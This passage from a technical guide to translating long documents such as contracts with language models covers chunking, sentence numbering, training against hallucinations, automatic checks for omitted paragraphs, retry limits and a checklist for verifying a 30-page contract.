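The same method works with paragraphs, which suit a contract better because no paragraph is then split. Suppose five paragraphs have 250, 250, 260, 240 and 100 tokens. Filling each chunk up to 512 tokens gives chunks of 500, 500 and 100. The fixed-range algorithm can't end a chunk after paragraph 1, which is six tokens short of the minimum, so it joins paragraphs 1 and 2. Joining paragraphs 3 and 4 would leave paragraph 5 alone and below the minimum, so the algorithm makes paragraph 3 a chunk and joins 4 with 5, which gives chunks of 500, 260 and 340.

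Sometimes no division keeps every chunk within the allowed range. A text of 513 tokens, for example, can be divided within the range only if a sentence ends after exactly 256 or 257 tokens. When no division fits, the algorithm allows up to eight chunks outside the range and picks the division with the lowest penalty. A sentence longer than the maximum gets its own chunk.

#### What the minimum length adds

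Wang, Lin and colleagues trained TowerInstruct on chunks cut in different ways and had each version translate text cut in the same way. The table shows the best BLEU score for each method.

| Test texts | Up to 512 tokens | 256 to 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks, from English | 39.0 | 39.6 |
| TED talks, into English | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Chinese web novels, into English | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Global Voices news, from English | 42.2 | 42.0 |

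The largest gain is hard to trust. A BLEU score of 67 is extremely high for translated talks, and the model may have memorised some of the English because its training data also included TED talks. A model trained with a lighter method, which changes far fewer parameters, scored only 43.9 BLEU on these talks but almost the same on COMET. The minimum length made no real difference on Global Voices, which the researchers chose to be independent of the training data.

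Splitting itself mattered much more. Before this training, TowerInstruct scored 6.5 on whole talks translated from English and 32.2 on separate chunks. After training, a version that translated whole documents had a repetition rate of 13.6% on the talks, compared with 1.1% for one that translated chunks. But loops can still occur with chunks, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B on Global Voices, where the repetition rate was 2.2% with chunks and zero with whole documents.

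The exact chunk length seems to matter little. Scores for translating the talks from English stayed between 39.4 and 39.7 whether the chunks had up to 256, 256 to 512 or 512 to 768 tokens. But splitting makes translations less consistent. The models trained with access to whole documents translated names more uniformly. Anyone who splits a contract should therefore supply a glossary with every request.

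The minimum length was not tested on a commercial model without further training. It costs nothing to use, but it probably does little beyond preventing very short leftover pieces.

### Numbering the sentences

A model can still skip a sentence in a short chunk. *LOONG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation agent that checks for this after every reply. The agent translates five sentences at a time, each with a number and start and end markers. The prompt requires the model to keep all the markers and forbids merging, splitting, reordering or omitting sentences.

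If the output doesn't match the source, the software divides the passage in half and has the model translate each half separately. It continues until the output matches or only one sentence is left. Suppose the model keeps leaving out sentence 4 of five:

1. The first reply lacks sentence 4, so the software makes separate requests for sentences 1 and 2 and for sentences 3 to 5.
2. The first half matches. The second doesn't, so the software requests sentence 3 alone and sentences 4 and 5 together.
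3. The reply for sentences 4 and 5 still lacks sentence 4, so the software requests each of them separately.

This takes seven requests instead of one. If every reply with more than one sentence failed, it would take nine.

The researchers say that this guarantees an aligned translation, but the guarantee covers only the markers. A model can write the marker for sentence 4 and then translate only half of the sentence. When a single sentence is left, the software accepts the reply without a further check. In the water notice, the translations without *Für Säuglinge* and *nicht* would both pass. The rule against merging sentences can also make the translation stiffer than necessary. Numbering the paragraphs of a contract instead of its sentences would avoid this and still reveal a missing paragraph.

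#### What Loong gained

Loong also stores summaries, earlier sentence pairs and facts about the people and places in the text. Before translating each passage, it retrieves the most relevant notes and selects those that might help. To train this selection, the researchers had the model try seven selections at each step and translate the passage five times with each. They then trained it to prefer the selections that led to higher COMET scores.

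Loong's reported gain of up to 13.0 points is for translation into English with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with translating sentence by sentence. The score is the average of two COMET scores and a language model's rating. With the stronger Qwen3-14B, the gain on the same test was only 2.2 points. A plain conversation with one passage per turn came within 0.2 points of Loong.

Training accounts for much of the benefit. On news translated from English, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.3 when it translated sentence by sentence, 75.4 with Loong's method but no training, and 80.2 with both. Someone who copies the workflow without the training may see no improvement in quality. The researchers didn't test the numbering and halving on their own, so we don't know how many omissions they prevented.

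Loong's advantage was clearest on a very long text. Qwen3-8B was used to translate 12 chapters (almost 52,000 words) of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West* into Portuguese. The plain conversation failed because it exceeded the context window at around line 160, while Loong finished. A 30-page contract fits in one conversation in most current models. For a 200-page contract, it would be safer to start a new conversation for each part and carry over the glossary.

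### Training a model to hallucinate less

Developers can also reduce the number of errors that need checking. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, trained a model on pairs of good and bad translations of the same sentence. They used ALMA-7B-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, and produced all the training pairs automatically:

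1. The model translated between 2 million and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages.
2. BLASER 2.0-QE, one of the better detectors in the HalOmi tests, rated how closely each translation matched its source, from 1 to 5. The researchers converted this rating *B* into a hallucination score of 1 − *B*/5 and counted 0.5 or more as a hallucination.
3. For each hallucination, the model produced 40 new translations, and LaBSE picked the one closest in meaning to the source.
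4. If the new translation scored below 0.5, the two versions became a training pair.

Hallucinations were so rare that 10 million sentences yielded only 671 pairs for German.

Training made the good translation more probable and widened the gap in probability between it and the bad one. Training only on the good translations lowered the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.078%, while training only on the gap raised it to 3.6%, mostly because the model broke down in Russian. Doing both lowered the rate to 0.005%.

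The researchers measured the final result on nearly half a million other news sentences. The average number of hallucinations per language fell by 96%, from 599 to 24. For Chinese, it fell from 2,192 to 80. General translation quality barely changed when they mixed in ordinary training pairs. In French, Italian and Spanish, which were not part of this training, the rate fell by 89%.

The same detector chose the training examples and measured the result, so a model could have learned to avoid what the detector flags. Two checks reduce this concern. Native speakers confirmed serious errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones, and a separate test for repeated phrases also showed an improvement. But the reduction was smaller for milder cases, at 87% with a threshold of 0.45 and 75% with a threshold of 0.40.

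Repetitions made up 58% to 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can prevent repetitions and wildly wrong sentences in short news text, but it doesn't show that the model would leave out fewer clauses in a contract.

In *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation*, Kim, Sker and Kim (2026) instead tried to keep omissions and hallucinations out of the training data. They had a language model translate 20,000 news articles into German and discarded about a quarter of them using three automatic scores. A small model trained on a sample of the rest scored 16.0 BLEU, compared with 15.1 without the filter. They did not count omissions or hallucinations in the model's output.

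### Checking each reply before accepting it

Users of commercial models can't retrain them, but they can reject bad replies. Yu (2026), in *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation*, describes a web-based translation system that accepts each reply only after it passes several checks, even if the request finished without a technical error.

The system first checks the reason the interface gives for why the reply ended. It rejects a reply that stopped at the length limit, and it treats an empty reply as a failure even if the interface reports success. If a content filter stopped the reply, the system tries other models.

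The system also looks for source-language residue, meaning long stretches of text that the model copied instead of translating. The test differs by language because some overlap is normal. A translation can properly contain English names, so the system flags only long runs of English. For Japanese sources it looks for kana, the phonetic characters, because many of the other Japanese characters also appear in correct Chinese translations.

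The system withholds the first 64 characters of each reply until it has checked them for copied source text or instructions. In one case, a model began repeating its own instructions on the reader's screen. Withholding the opening would have prevented this, with a delay of about 1.5 seconds.

#### A rule for missing paragraphs

The omission check was added after a model returned one fluent paragraph for a chunk of 30 and the reply passed every check that existed at the time. The saved translation had 600 paragraphs, while the source had 629. Counting paragraphs in each chunk makes this kind of omission easier to notice. The translation had 95% of the paragraphs in the whole document, which might not have looked alarming, but only 3% of those in that chunk.

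The new rule rejects a reply only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The translation has fewer than 70% as many paragraphs as the source.
- It has less than 15% as many characters as the source.

The rule would catch the chunk with one paragraph out of 30, but it lets very large omissions through. Suppose a source has ten paragraphs of equal length and a complete translation would have as many characters as the source.

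| Paragraphs missing | Paragraphs kept | Characters against source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | Accepted |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | Accepted |
| 8 | 20% | 20% | Accepted |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | Rejected |

The system accepts a translation that has lost four of the ten paragraphs, because it meets the condition on paragraphs but not the one on characters. The rule is even weaker for Chinese into English, because English usually has several times as many characters. The rule also ignores sources with fewer than four paragraphs or 400 characters, so it would never apply to the landlord's letter.

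Yu chose these limits in response to the incident and doesn't present them as a general test of completeness. They suit a system that must avoid rejecting good translations of informal and literary texts. For a contract, either condition alone should trigger a review, and the limits should be much stricter, so that any difference in the number of paragraphs is checked.

The published tests don't show how well the checks work in practice. The software passed 38 tests and correctly classified 14 sample replies, but these samples were written by hand to exercise the rules. As Yu points out, they can't be used to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Yu also hasn't tested the system on legal texts.

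### Retrying a chunk that failed

Sending the same request again may produce the same error, especially at temperature zero, so the retry should change something, such as the passage length, the sampling or the model.

The best evidence for changing the sampling or the model on a retry comes from Tang and colleagues, who tried several ways to repair sentences their model had hallucinated. When the model produced 40 new translations and LaBSE chose among them, the detector accepted the result in 99.6% of cases on average. Switching to a larger version of NLLB worked in 96.5% of cases, but only 86.9% for Chinese. The tests covered only hallucinations in single sentences, so they don't show how often a retry restores a missing paragraph. For omissions, halving the chunk is a sensible first step, since shorter passages lose less text.

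A system that retries also has to discard the right part of the failed reply. If the connection drops, Yu's system normally keeps the complete paragraphs and requests a translation of the rest. An early version also kept complete sentences when it couldn't tell which paragraph they belonged to, so it sometimes matched them to the wrong place and silently skipped a sentence of the source. After a large omission, the system now discards the entire reply, because the surviving paragraph may come from anywhere in the chunk.

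When a model translates the chunks in a single conversation, it is best to remove a failed reply before trying again. Otherwise the incomplete or invented text stays in the model's context for later chunks.

Retries need a limit. In one replayed series of failures, an older version of Yu's system made 104 requests, some of them to retired models or models it had already tried. Excluding those models reduced the number to 32. For a contract, two or three attempts per chunk are enough before a person takes over.

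Retrying can fix only the errors that the checks find. Suppose five chunks have lost text and the checks catch three. Even if every retry succeeds, two chunks will still be missing text. Better checks therefore help more than additional retries.

### Whether a second pass restores missing text

A refinement pass, in which a model revises the finished translation, could in principle restore a missing sentence, but Tan and colleagues found that it mostly improves the style.

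Professional translators rated four models' translations of fiction before and after a request for general improvement. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

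Accuracy, which covers omissions and additions, fell for three of the four models even though their overall scores rose. A more elaborate method with separate steps for research, drafting, refinement and proofreading lowered accuracy for all four.

A smaller study gave a more favourable result. Translators compared DeepSeek-V3 translations of passages before and after refinement. For accuracy, they preferred the refined version in 50% of cases and the original in 16%, and called the rest equal. The advantage came almost entirely from Spanish, where they preferred the refined version in 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties. In German, they preferred it in 14 of 27, so refinement can improve accuracy but doesn't do so reliably.

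Tan and colleagues did not report how many omissions the second pass restored or created, but there is some reason to doubt that it restored many. When a model refined whole documents, it often changed less than 5% of the words, and GPT-4o changed about 1%. When models refined one segment at a time, they typically changed 25% to 40%, but they were revising existing segments, and a paragraph missing from the translation has no segment of its own to revise.

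The changes also don't concentrate on doubtful passages. In a test, DeepSeek-V3's low confidence in a word was no better than chance at predicting that the word would change. For a contract, it is safer to retranslate the passages that failed a check than to rewrite the whole text. Anyone who does run a refinement pass needs to repeat all the checks afterwards.

### A checklist for a 30-page contract

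The limits below are starting points and may need adjusting to the languages and the text.

1. Compare the extracted text with the original file, including footnotes, tables, annexes and scanned pages. A later check can't find text that never reached the translation system.
2. Number the source paragraphs. List every deadline, amount, party, exception and cross-reference, and prepare a glossary of the defined terms.
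3. Cut the contract between paragraphs into chunks of roughly 256 to 512 tokens, which gives about 25 chunks. Keep each heading with the text below it.
4. With a general language model, send the full source first and then one chunk per turn. Ask for a complete translation that keeps the paragraph numbers, and leave repetition penalties off.
5. Save each reply together with the reason it ended. Reject it if it is empty, was cut off or is in the wrong language, or if a paragraph number is missing or occurs twice.
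6. Flag chunks whose length ratio differs from the contract's median by more than about 15%. A single missing sentence can stay within this limit, so also run an alignment check and a search for repeated phrases.
7. Retranslate a failed chunk in two halves, then with another model. After that, give it to a translator.
8. Join the chunks, check the boundaries for duplicates and look up every item from the list in step 2. Repeat the paragraph count on the final file, after all formatting and editing.

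Someone who knows both languages must still compare the entire translation with the source, ideally by taking each source sentence in turn and finding it in the translation. At two minutes per 100 words, checking 7,500 words takes about two and a half hours, which is little compared with the consequences of a missed deadline.

If there isn't time to read everything, the reader should start with the flagged chunks and the clauses on payment, deadlines, liability, termination and exceptions. Words such as *nicht* ("not"), *nur* ("only") and *es sei denn* ("unless") need particular attention because an automatic check can easily miss their omission. Whoever relies on the translation needs to know which clauses weren't read. A lawyer should also read any clause whose exact wording could decide a dispute, since even a complete translation may use a term with a different legal meaning.
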